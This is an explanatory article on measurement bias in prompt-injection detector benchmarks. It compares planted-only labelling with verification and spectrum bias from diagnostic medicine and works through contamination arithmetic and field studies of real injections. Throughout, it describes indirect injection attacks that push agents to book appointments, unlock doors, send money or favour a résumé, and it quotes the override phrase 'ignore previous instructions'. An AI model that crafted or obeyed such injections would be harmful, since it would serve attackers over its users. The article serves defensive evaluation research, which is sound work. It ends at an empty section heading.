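# Verification bias in prompt injection benchmarks that contain only planted attacks

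## How injection detectors are scored and where the labels come from

A prompt injection is text in the content an AI system reads that is intended to make the system follow someone other than its user or operator. One defence is a detector, a program that flags such text before the system acts on it. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of test items, each labelled as an injection or as benign. In most of these benchmarks, only the injections that the creators planted are labelled as injections, and everything else counts as benign.

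Medical researchers judge a new test by comparing its results with each patient's true condition. When they establish the true condition for only some patients, the measured accuracy can be wrong, an error they call verification bias. Much of what clinical epidemiology has learned about this and related errors applies to injection benchmarks, but some of it does not, because the benchmarks get their labels in a different way.

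### What a detector does

An agent here is a large language model that can call functions, known as tools, to search an inbox, read a web page, look up bank transactions or send a payment. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the tool output and decides on the next step. The tool output is usually text, and it goes into the same running input as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the security problem to the fact that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anyone who can write into something the agent will later read can try to give it orders.

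Such an attack is called an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything to the model. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for good reviews of a dentist on a health service. The agent calls the review tool, and one of the reviews it gets back is an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent then books one.

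A detector screens each tool output before the agent's model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human. Liu tested fifteen trained detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and two general-purpose models that were prompted to judge whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. Both kinds can fail by letting the dentist review through or by flagging something harmless. In one of Liu's banking tasks, a detector called PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a tool's short message confirming a password change. If the software drops that message, the user may lose the whole task even though there was no attack.

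### The two-by-two table

Every injection detector score comes from a table with four cells. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 tool outputs, 50 of which contain an injection.

| | Contains an injection | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In an example set of 1,000 items, 50 contain an injection, and a detector flags 40 of these along with 19 of the 950 benign items. Recall is the share of injections that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an injection, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. Prevalence is the share of all screened items that contain an injection, here 5%. Recall is calculated only from the injections and the false-positive rate only from the benign items, but precision uses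 both, so it also depends on prevalence.

Most detectors give each item a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Liu therefore reports recall at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of the benign items, reasoning that an agent in ordinary use meets far more benign outputs than injected ones and that frequent false alarms would be unacceptable. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but recall then depends on the benign labels too, because the benign items determine the threshold.

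The detector's output determines an item's row, but choosing its column requires knowing whether the item actually contains an injection. The procedure used to establish this is the reference standard.

### How authors build a planted-only benchmark

Planting attacks makes the reference standard easy to produce. Benchmark developers collect or write attack strings, insert them into content at chosen places, and label the results positive. They label content negative if they inserted nothing into it. The record of what they inserted serves as the reference standard, so no one has to read the items to label them.

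BIPIA, an early benchmark, uses this method with existing material. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, took 100 real emails, 3,000 items from public collections of news stories and tables, and 100 faulty Python programs with their solutions from Stack Overflow. They wrote 250 attack instructions and inserted them at the beginning, middle or end of each text. The test half combines 50 emails with 75 text attacks at three positions to make 11,250 attacked email prompts, so each email appears 225 times.

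Zhan and colleagues built InjecAgent from templates instead. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 17 user requests, each with a mock tool response that had a placeholder in a field an outsider could edit. In the dentist example, that field is the body of the review. They put each of 62 attacker instructions, such as a request to unlock the user's front door, into each placeholder. All 1,054 resulting test cases contain an attack, so InjecAgent on its own can yield a recall but no false-positive rate.

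AgentDojo is closer to a working system. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, each with tools that read and change stored data. They wrote some of the dummy data by hand and generated the rest with language models, then inspected everything the models wrote. Placeholders in the data mark where an attack can go. The first version had 97 user tasks, and pairing each with every attacker goal in the same environment gave 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Users of AgentDojo can also run each task without an attack.

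These three benchmarks were designed to test whether a model obeys the planted instruction, not to score detectors, so they count successful attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues did try a detector as one of several defences, but judged it by how often attacks still succeeded and how many user tasks the agent could still finish. Anyone who wants a two-by-two table for a detector has to do some conversion first.

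Liu's conversion of AgentDojo uses the correct sequence of tool calls that the benchmark provides for every user task. Liu executed those calls without a language model and recorded 339 tool outputs from the clean environment. Liu then put an attack into every placeholder, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. Searching the outputs for the attack string would have failed because AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long text when it formats an output. With three attack templates, the procedure gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs.

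Those counts add up to three times 339. A second set, with five other templates, has 720 injected and 975 benign items, which add up to five times 339. Both sets are consistent with 144 outputs that contain a placeholder and 195 that do not, repeated once per template. If so, the 585 benign items are 195 distinct texts, each present three times. A 1% false-positive rate allows five flagged items out of 585. Because identical texts get identical scores, only one distinct text can be flagged, so very few labels determine the threshold.

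WAInjectBench, by contrast, exists to test detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a different group from the one behind the replay experiment, gathered 991 malicious text segments from five published attacks on web agents and 2,707 benign ones. Two annotators read the malicious segments and agreed that 601 contained an explicit instruction. The rest try to steer the agent without one, for instance through a misleading image caption. For the benign side the group looked for the same kinds of text:

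| Kind of text | Benign segments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and issue reports | 806 | Reddit and GitLab content in two test environments for web agents |
| Emails and messages | 173 | The non-spam part of two public spam collections |
| Image captions | 226 | Captions a model wrote for clean images |
| Web interface text | 1,502 | A test environment and a public dataset for web agents |

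The false-positive rate also depends on the unit being scored. WAInjectBench scores segments, but a web page can be flagged because of a false alarm on any one of its segments. The comment pages average 6.7 segments each. Assuming that false alarms occur independently across segments, the group calculates that a false-positive rate of 2.5% per segment becomes 15.5% per page.

### Where the benign items come from

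The positive labels in all these benchmarks come from knowing where someone inserted an attack. The negative labels lack this shared basis, and their quality depends on where the benign items came from.

Some benign items are synthetic and benign by construction, such as AgentDojo's dummy calendar entries. AgentDojo created its environment and controlled what went into it, so a clean run contains no attack unless someone made a mistake. Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and obtained 1,533 clean outputs. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, but Liu concedes that real tool outputs are messier than either simulation.

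Other benign items are collected from existing sources and presumed benign. The emails in WAInjectBench are labelled benign because they come from the non-spam part of a spam collection, whose annotators were labelling spam rather than injections. Liu also used 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages to measure false alarms on ordinary text, and writes, "Every chunk is benign." That is very probably true of nearly all of them, but it is presumed from their source and not established for each passage. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) show in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that ordinary web pages can already contain injections that no benchmark author planted.

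A more recent approach pairs every attacked page with a control page that is identical except that it lacks the injection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published 38,675 such pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, because attacked and benign pages from separate sources tend to differ in topic, layout or style, and a detector can score well by learning those differences. Most of the injections (32,187) came from live websites. The researchers rewrote the page around each of these to remove private information, then inserted the injection word for word into the rewritten page. The labels therefore still record where an injection was inserted, even though the attacks are real. Any other injection on a page would also be copied into its control, so a language model checked that every control page looked benign in each of the benchmark's four formats.

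### The same problem in clinical terms

Medicine has established terms for this kind of evaluation. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues), a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines the index test as the test under evaluation, the target condition as the disease it should detect, and the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the disease is present. It reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. These terms apply to injection detection as follows.

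| Diagnostic study | Injection benchmark |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item: a tool output, page or text segment |
| Target condition | Presence of an injection |
| Index test | Detector |
| Reference standard | Record of insertion, human review or a panel of models |
| Sensitivity | Recall |
| Specificity | One minus the false-positive rate |
| Positive predictive value | Precision |
| Cases and controls | Attacked items and benign items |

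A planted-only benchmark is like what clinicians call a case-control or two-gate study, in which investigators recruit people with confirmed disease separately from people without it. They estimate sensitivity from the cases and specificity from the controls. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that investigators can't estimate predictive value directly, because they set the ratio of cases to controls. They add that such studies tend to recruit the sickest patients and the healthiest controls, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

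Clinicians use this design when they have to. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, adopted it for a study of hearing tests at school entry because so few children had the condition. Benchmark authors have a similar justification, since a random sample of web pages would have to be enormous to contain a useful number of injections. They can also control their cases in ways clinicians cannot. BIPIA's method is like infecting healthy volunteers, and a BrowseSafe++ pair is like the same patient with and without the disease. This control makes planted benchmarks worth correcting rather than discarding.

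Five faults can distort a detector's benchmark scores. First, an unplanted injection among the benign items carries the wrong label, so a detector that flags it is scored as having raised a false alarm. Second, the planted attacks may differ in case mix, the proportions of easy and hard kinds, from the attacks a deployed agent meets. Third, the benchmark's designers set the prevalence of attacks, which is 432 in 1,017 for Liu's first AgentDojo set, and precision changes with prevalence. Fourth, researchers who use real traffic often apply the reference standard only to some items, typically those a detector has flagged. This is called partial verification. Fifth, the reference standard, whether a person or another model, can itself be wrong.

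Verification bias in the textbook sense arises only when some of the tested cases are checked against a reference standard and others are not. In the textbook case, doctors order the reference standard mainly for patients who have tested positive, because it is invasive or costly. If they check only the positives, Pavlou and colleagues note, the sensitivity estimate is too high, because missed cases are never found, and the specificity estimate is too low. In a planted-only benchmark, each item is labeled before any detector runs, according to who put the text there, so a detector's result doesn't affect which items get checked.

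The term "verification bias" is partly an analogy here. In both clinical studies and planted-only benchmarks, nobody has established the true status of some items. Clinical studies commonly leave such patients out of the calculation, whereas a planted-only benchmark counts such items as negatives. The usual clinical correction, by Begg and Greenes, does not transfer directly either. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes it as starting from patients, some with positive and some with negative test results, whose status was checked against the reference standard. When a benchmark takes its labels from the insertion record, nobody has checked either the items the detector flagged or the items it passed.

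The term "verification bias" applies literally when a detector helps choose which examples get checked. Chen and colleagues selected production pages that a deployed classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. Only these pages went to the three models that decided which ones contained a real injection.

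## Real injections hidden among the benign examples

When a benchmark counts an unplanted injection as benign, it records a false positive for a detector that flags the injection and a true negative for one that misses it. Both errors favour detectors that miss unplanted injections.

### How the wrong labels change the scores

Let c be the contamination, meaning the fraction of items labelled benign that are really unplanted injections. Let f be the detector's true false-positive rate and r its recall on the unplanted injections. The detector flags a fraction f of the truly benign items and a fraction r of the hidden injections, and the benchmark counts both as false alarms:

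measured false-positive rate = (1 − c) × f + c × r

The measured rate therefore differs from the true rate by c × (r − f). The measured rate is too high whenever the detector flags unplanted injections more often than benign items, as any useful detector should.

For precision, let P be the number of planted injections the detector flags, U the number of unplanted injections it flags, and F the number of truly benign items it flags:

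measured precision = P / (P + U + F)

true precision = (P + U) / (P + U + F)

Measured precision can only be too low, by U / (P + U + F). Recall usually errs the other way. The benchmark calculates it from the planted injections alone, but if unplanted ones make up a share u of all the injections in the test set, then:

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on planted injections + u × r

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 tool outputs containing 500 planted and 50 unplanted injections. It catches 95% of the planted ones and 60% of the unplanted ones, and its actual false-positive rate is 0.5%.

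| | Items | Flagged | Benchmark's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted injections | 500 | 475 | Injection |
| Unplanted injections | 50 | 30 | Benign |
| Benign outputs | 9,450 | 47 | Benign |

The contamination is 50 in 9,500, or about 0.53%. This is enough to change every score:

| | Measured | True |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.81% | 0.50% |
| Precision | 86.1% | 91.5% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 91.8% |

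Of the 77 detections the benchmark counts as false alarms, 30 (about 39%) are real injections. An engineer who tunes the detector to avoid those 77 detections would be training it to ignore attacks.

The overall recall of 91.8% is less informative than it looks because it depends on the number of planted attacks. With 5,000 planted injections instead of 500, the same detector would have an overall recall of 94.7%. The 60% recall is the relevant measure of how the detector handles attacks already present in this kind of content, and it cannot be estimated from the benchmark's scores.

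### Correcting the false-positive rate

Machine learning researchers know the same equation from positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with datasets where some positives carry a label and everything else is unknown. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, solve it for the true rate:

f = (measured false-positive rate − c × r) / (1 − c)

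They assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so that recall on the labelled ones also holds for the hidden ones. Planted injections come from a benchmark's templates and unplanted ones come from strangers with their own aims, so there is little reason to expect equal recall. In the example above, using 95% for r instead of the correct 60% gives a corrected false-positive rate of 0.31%, when the true rate is 0.50%. For a detector with a measured rate under 0.5%, the same mistake would produce a negative rate. Jain and colleagues tested their method on twelve public datasets by hiding known positives at random, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

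A more cautious approach treats r as unknown. Because r lies between 0 and 1, the true rate lies between (measured rate − c) / (1 − c) and (measured rate) / (1 − c), which are 0.29% and 0.81% in the example. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) develops bounds of this kind for every position in a detector's ranking of the items. All of these corrections need an estimate of c, which requires checking a sample of the collected items.

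### When contamination matters

Contamination matters when c × r is comparable to f. The next table varies only the true false-positive rate, keeping the 50 unplanted injections and 60% recall from the example.

| True false-positive rate | Measured rate | Share of counted false alarms that are real injections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.26% | 3% |
| 2% | 2.31% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 0.81% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.41% | 77% |
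| 0% | 0.32% | 100% |

Mislabeled injections barely change a poor detector's measured false-positive rate, but they keep a perfect detector's rate from falling below 0.32%. Current detectors fall at both ends of this table. When Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-6 Astra to look for injections, it flagged 14.3% of their control pages in HTML form, and half a percent of contamination would have changed that figure little. But Liu found that the smaller of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged none of the clean outputs from either simulated agent environment. For a detector that good, a handful of wrong labels in a collected test set could account for the entire measured false-positive rate.

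Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A has a true false-positive rate of 0.5% and catches 20% of the unplanted injections, while detector B has a rate of 0.3% and catches 90%. B is better on both measures, but on the 9,500 outputs labelled benign, A gets 57 counted false alarms and B gets 73, so their measured false-positive rates are 0.60% and 0.77%.

Common summary scores such as the area under the ROC curve can hide the problem. This area is the chance that a detector scores a random injection above a random benign item. By the formula in Jain and colleagues, contamination of 0.53% lowers a true area of 0.993 only to 0.990. The damage is concentrated among the highest-scoring items labelled benign, which set the threshold when researchers report recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

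The value of c depends on where the content came from. It may be negligible for random web pages, since Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Even if their keyword search missed nine out of ten injected pages, this contamination would matter only for a detector with a false-positive rate of around 0.01% or less.

For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see. In about 1% of the résumés, they found hidden text that appeared intended to manipulate the screening. If a benchmark author collected such résumés as benign and set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that ranked every résumé with a hidden injection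 above every clean one would reach that limit by flagging real injections.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of these résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to look for injections, had a recall of 7% and a precision of 58.3%, meaning that it flagged 12 résumés, 7 of which were injected. If someone had assumed all 10,000 were benign, PromptArmor's measured false-positive rate would have been 0.12% instead of 0.05%, and 7 of the 12 apparent false positives would have been real injections. Although PromptArmor misses 93% of the injections, the few it catches would more than double its measured false-positive rate because its true rate is so low.

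More than 90% of the injected résumés contain only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instruction to the model. People may disagree about whether these are prompt injections. Counting only explicit instructions would reduce the contamination to roughly 0.1% in one of the two hireEZ datasets and 0.04% in the other, which is still the same order of magnitude as PromptArmor's true false-positive rate.

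### Choosing benign content

In synthetic content, c is zero apart from mistakes. But synthetic content is less realistic, which can matter a lot because detectors react strongly to the form of a text. Liu found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Deleting the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, while keeping the values, cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. If a simulation formats its records differently from the agent someone plans to deploy, the measured false-positive rate could be wrong by tens of percentage points, whereas contamination in the worked example moved it by a third of a point. For most detectors, unrealistic benign text is therefore a bigger problem than contamination, which matters more only when the false-positive rate is already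 very low.

Collected content keeps its real formatting and clutter, but its contamination varies widely between sources. Using old text is one way to reduce contamination. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset of attacks from a public competition, includes a test of the competition's detectors on 1,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which researchers described in 2004. Nobody was writing instructions to language models then, so any flag on those emails is a false alarm. One detector flagged none of them, and the others flagged 4.0% to 5.7%. But office email from that era may not represent the newsletters and automated notifications in a present-day inbox. Using old text also doesn't rule out hidden keywords, which Zhang and colleagues found in 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were mostly trying to fool keyword searches.

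Recent content from places where people could gain from planting an injection is riskier. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identifies 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as a demand for a positive review. These were found by searching for known phrases, so there may have been more. A benchmark author looking for long, formal, harmless documents could easily have chosen one.

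A source's own security checks don't guarantee that its contents are benign either. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of seven public registries of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. The scanner flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that said they already screened their contents. A skill can do harm through its code without containing an injection, so these numbers don't give a value for c, but they show that not everything in a registry can be assumed benign.

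The paired pages in BrowseSafe++ fall between synthetic and collected content, since each control page keeps the layout and most of the clutter of a real page. A language model checks the harmless control pages. If it classifies one as an attack, Chen and colleagues try again with the injection in a different place, and they drop the pair after three failures. Harmless pages that look suspicious are the most likely to trigger false alarms, so removing them may make detectors look better than they are. This step also drops pairs in which the injection fails to appear in all four page formats, and in total it reduced the pages from live websites from 48,092 to 33,561.

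### Label errors in published benchmarks

Few benchmark authors have gone back to read their benign items. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) did so on a very small scale when they audited the evaluation of their own detector, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools. The test corpus has 5,000 records, 1,521 of them labelled benign. The researchers took the labels from the source collections or templates, and no one annotated the records independently.

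CASCADE's full pipeline flagged 178 of the benign records, including 143 that a simpler set of rules had passed. The researchers read 8 of those 143, chosen at random. One was clearly mislabelled, since it asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system and ended with a string of adversarial text. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus had no suitable label for. Four were ordinary requests, including one about repairing a cracked pipe.

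One wrong label in a sample of eight is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 2% to 47%, and it applies only to the 143 flagged records, not to the whole benign class. It is also debatable whether a harmful request counts as a prompt injection. The audit does show that the benign class contains errors, and that a correct detection can be scored as a false positive.

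Labelling errors can multiply in the same corpus. About two-thirds of its records consist of another text inside a fixed wrapper, and where the researchers could trace a wrapped record to its source, the labels always matched. They sorted the 5,000 records into 1,286 families of related texts, the largest with eleven records. One mislabelled source text can therefore produce several mislabelled records, which a detector will tend to flag or miss together.

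Shire and Kim (2026) also accepted source labels without relabelling when they built the main *PIDS-Bench* corpus of 35,000 prompts from public datasets and generated templates. They then used a language model to paraphrase each benign prompt, and the paraphrase kept the original's label. They acknowledge that some label noise may remain.

Shire and Kim did audit a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security topics, which they had designed to provoke false alarms. The first author read a sample of 200 and judged 3 of them not clearly benign. A second annotator, who couldn't see the existing labels, agreed on 199 of the 200. They take the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, but it measures how consistently the two readers judge, not how often the original labels were wrong. The three reclassified prompts suggest a contamination rate of about 1.5%.

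Mislabelled injections would hardly change the false-positive rate on this set. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, flagged 38% of the security prompts. Even if 1.5% were injections and it caught them all, the true false-positive rate would still be about 37%. Mislabelling could matter more on the unaudited test set, where the same detector flagged only 1.24% of the benign prompts, or about 23 out of 1,848. If just nine of those 23 were injections, the true rate would be about 0.76%. An audit would therefore have been more useful on the test set.

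Shire and Kim also argue that mislabelled injections could only raise the measured false-positive rate. This holds only if r is greater than f, as it is for nearly every detector. DataSentinel, another detector in the résumé study, caught 87% of the injected résumés with a precision of only 0.9%, which means it flagged more than 91% of the clean ones. Adding injections to that benign set would slightly lower its measured false-positive rate.

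Planted attacks can also be mislabelled. Liu first labelled an AgentDojo output as injected only if it contained the attack string word for word. Because of AgentDojo's line breaks, this search missed every output containing one particular attack template out of the three, so those outputs were labelled benign. The contamination formula applies here too, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the injection. Each template accounts for 144 injected outputs, so the benign set would have grown from 585 outputs to 729, almost 20% of them injected.

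An error of that size would have badly distorted the measured false-positive rates. At its default threshold, a Qwen model that Liu prompted to act as a judge flagged 6.7% of the benign outputs and 77.5% of the injected ones. If it caught the mislabelled template at the same rate as the other injections, its measured false-positive rate would have tripled to about 21%. PIGuard's would have risen from 20% to about 30%, a smaller proportional increase because its rate was already high.

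Liu fixed the labels by comparing each output with a clean replay instead. Line breaks don't affect this comparison, because any difference between the two outputs must come from the attack. All three templates then contributed the same number of injected outputs, as they should when each is inserted in the same places.

The comparison works because AgentDojo returns the same output every time it receives the same call. A live tool that adds a timestamp or fetches a changing web page would produce differences without any attack, and the comparison would label those harmless outputs as injections. It would also miss any injection that appears in both runs. A copy of someone's real inbox, for example, could already contain one, and the comparison would label it benign.

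## How planted attacks differ from attacks found outside benchmarks

A benchmark score can mislead even when every label is correct. Recall is an average over the attacks in the test set, so a detector scores well if the planted attacks are of kinds it detects easily. It may then do much worse on the attacks that reach a deployed agent. The false-positive rate likewise depends on the mix of benign text in the test set. Clinicians call this problem spectrum bias.

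### Spectrum bias in medicine

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. They argued that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless the study includes a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer but that proved disappointing after encouraging early results.

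The effect arises because a test's overall sensitivity is an average across the cases in the study. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 40% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 89.5% in a study where 90% of the cancer patients have advanced tumours, but 51% in a screening programme where only 20% of the cancers are advanced. The choice of controls matters too, because a marker may almost never be raised in healthy students but often be raised in people with an inflamed bowel, who are much more likely to be sent for the test. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that case-control studies are especially prone to this because they start with people whose disease status is already known.

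Two projects tried to measure how much design faults matter by comparing published studies with and without a given fault. They compared the studies' diagnostic odds ratios, meaning the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In 1999, Lijmer analysed 184 studies of 218 tests and concluded that flawed studies may overestimate accuracy, particularly when patients are not representative. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covers 487 studies, only one of which had no design deficiencies. Among these, studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had diagnostic odds ratios about 1.5 times as high as studies that did.

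Multiplying the diagnostic odds ratio by 1.5 can correspond to only a small change in sensitivity and specificity. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 36, and raising it to 54 is equivalent to a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 92%. But failing to enrol consecutive patients is a mild fault compared with planting every case. Pavlou and colleagues also note that the ratio can hide a bias that raises sensitivity while lowering specificity, because the two changes can cancel out. This could easily happen in an injection benchmark, where the attacks and the benign text often come from different sources.

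### Injections on the public web

Judging whether planted attacks are representative requires examples of attacks found outside benchmarks. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index internet-facing servers, brought the total to 15,387.

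These injections have little in common with the dentist review in InjecAgent, where an outsider tries to make an agent misuse a tool. Site operators themselves had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, and only 1.8% came from users' comments and posts. The purposes are different as well. In the full collection, where one injection can have several purposes, the researchers counted:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
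|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protecting content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting data | 13 |

The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for the model to return random numbers. By contrast, every attacker goal in AgentDojo is an action that the agent should not take, such as sending money.

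About 70% of the injections are in parts of a web response that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers. Headers, which a server sends before the page itself, contain 7,887 injections, just over half of the total. Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, styling hid 2,703 from human readers and only 236 were visible. Most of the others had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026.

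Many agents never receive the injections in headers, because their software passes only the page's text to the model. Even a complete census of the web would therefore not show the mix of attacks a particular agent faces. Evaluators would also still have to decide whether to count injections, hosts or something else. The choice matters because 54 templates account for 95% of the collection, and some are concentrated on a few sites. One template that asks the model to tell a story makes up almost 10% of the injections but appears on only two hosts. Another, which asks for a fixed string repeated indefinitely, makes up 7% of the injections but appears on half of all the hosts. A detector that misses the story template loses almost ten points of recall if each injection counts equally, but only about a tenth of a point if each host counts equally.

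Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections using phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find attacks that directly instruct the model to drop its current task. They report that 99% of the injections contain a direct instruction of this kind, but because of the search method, this is weak evidence that real attacks are crude and easy to spot. A phrase search would probably miss most of the WAInjectBench attacks that contain no explicit instruction. The researchers call their results a lower bound and say they may have missed implicit, disguised and non-English injections.

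Google published a similar study of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and text meant to promote a business in AI-generated answers. The few attempts to steal data or delete files mostly looked like experiments by individuals. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

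Both studies searched Common Crawl with similar phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Common Crawl also lacks most social media and anything behind a login. Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase is noise without the underlying counts.

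Both studies are at least as informative about benign text as about attacks. Google's team found that most of their raw matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles that quote injections to discuss them. In the Common Crawl part of Khodayari and colleagues' study, 57% of the matches were not injections. These pages are like patients who have similar symptoms but a different disease. A benchmark whose benign side consists of calendar entries and bank records has no such pages. This omission can matter, because Shire and Kim's best detector raised about thirty times as many false alarms on harmless security prompts as on ordinary ones.

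### Injections in a browser agent's traffic

BrowseSafe++ gets closer to what an agent meets in use. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026, and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Pages remaining |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a classifier or matching a text pattern | 1,152,315 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
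| Judged by a panel of models to contain an injection | 58,036 |
| Rewritten to remove private information | 48,092 |
| Paired with a control and checked in four formats | 33,561 |
| Passed final review | 32,187 |

The researchers then added 6,488 pairs from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, whose injections are synthetic. In the combined set, 43% of the injections try to get the agent to take an unauthorised action, 34% try to disrupt its task, and 18% try to extract data. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, less than 0.1% try to extract data. The synthetic pairs can't explain the whole gap. Even if all of them were attempts to extract data, 399 of the production injections, or 1.2%, would be too.

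The locations of the attacks differ almost as much. About 86% of the BrowseSafe++ injections are in ordinary paragraphs, user-generated content, shared documents or messages, and only about 8% are in comments, attributes, structured data, hidden fields or hidden text.

Part of this difference is real, because a browser agent opens its user's email and shared documents, which are not in Common Crawl. But part of it comes from how the researchers built the benchmark. Their rule that each injection must appear in all four page formats, one of which is a screenshot, favours visible text. Attacks that both the classifier and the text patterns missed could not be included. BrowseSafe++ is therefore better evidence about agent traffic than a web archive is, but its proportions are not the true proportions of attacks on browser agents.

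The mix of production attacks also changes quickly. Attacks that try to give the model a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct production injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues classify each injection by type, location and goal, and had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025. A benchmark frozen then would contain none of the 133 new combinations that appeared by September 2026.

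The researchers tested detectors on 9,175 pairs that they had set aside. The recall figures in this table follow from the accuracy, false-positive rate and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) that they published for pages in HTML form:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

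Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters, for this task. They prompted the other models, which are general-purpose, to look for injections. Opus 5.5 gave no answer for about 5% of the pages, mostly because it refused, and its figures exclude those pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is impressive for a small model but hard to interpret, because it learned from 29,500 other pairs made by the same process. Only the injection keeps its original wording, so a trained detector might learn to notice the change in style, which would not help it on a real page. No direct evidence shows that BrowseSafe-Guard does this, but only a test on pages from another source could rule it out. Its false-positive rate already rises to 7.4% when it reads the same pages in Markdown, a plainer text format.

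The format also affects recall more for some types of attack than for others, even though every format contains the full injection. Chen and colleagues report that recall on the Markdown pages drops by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, including role changes, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions.

### Whether detector rankings carry over

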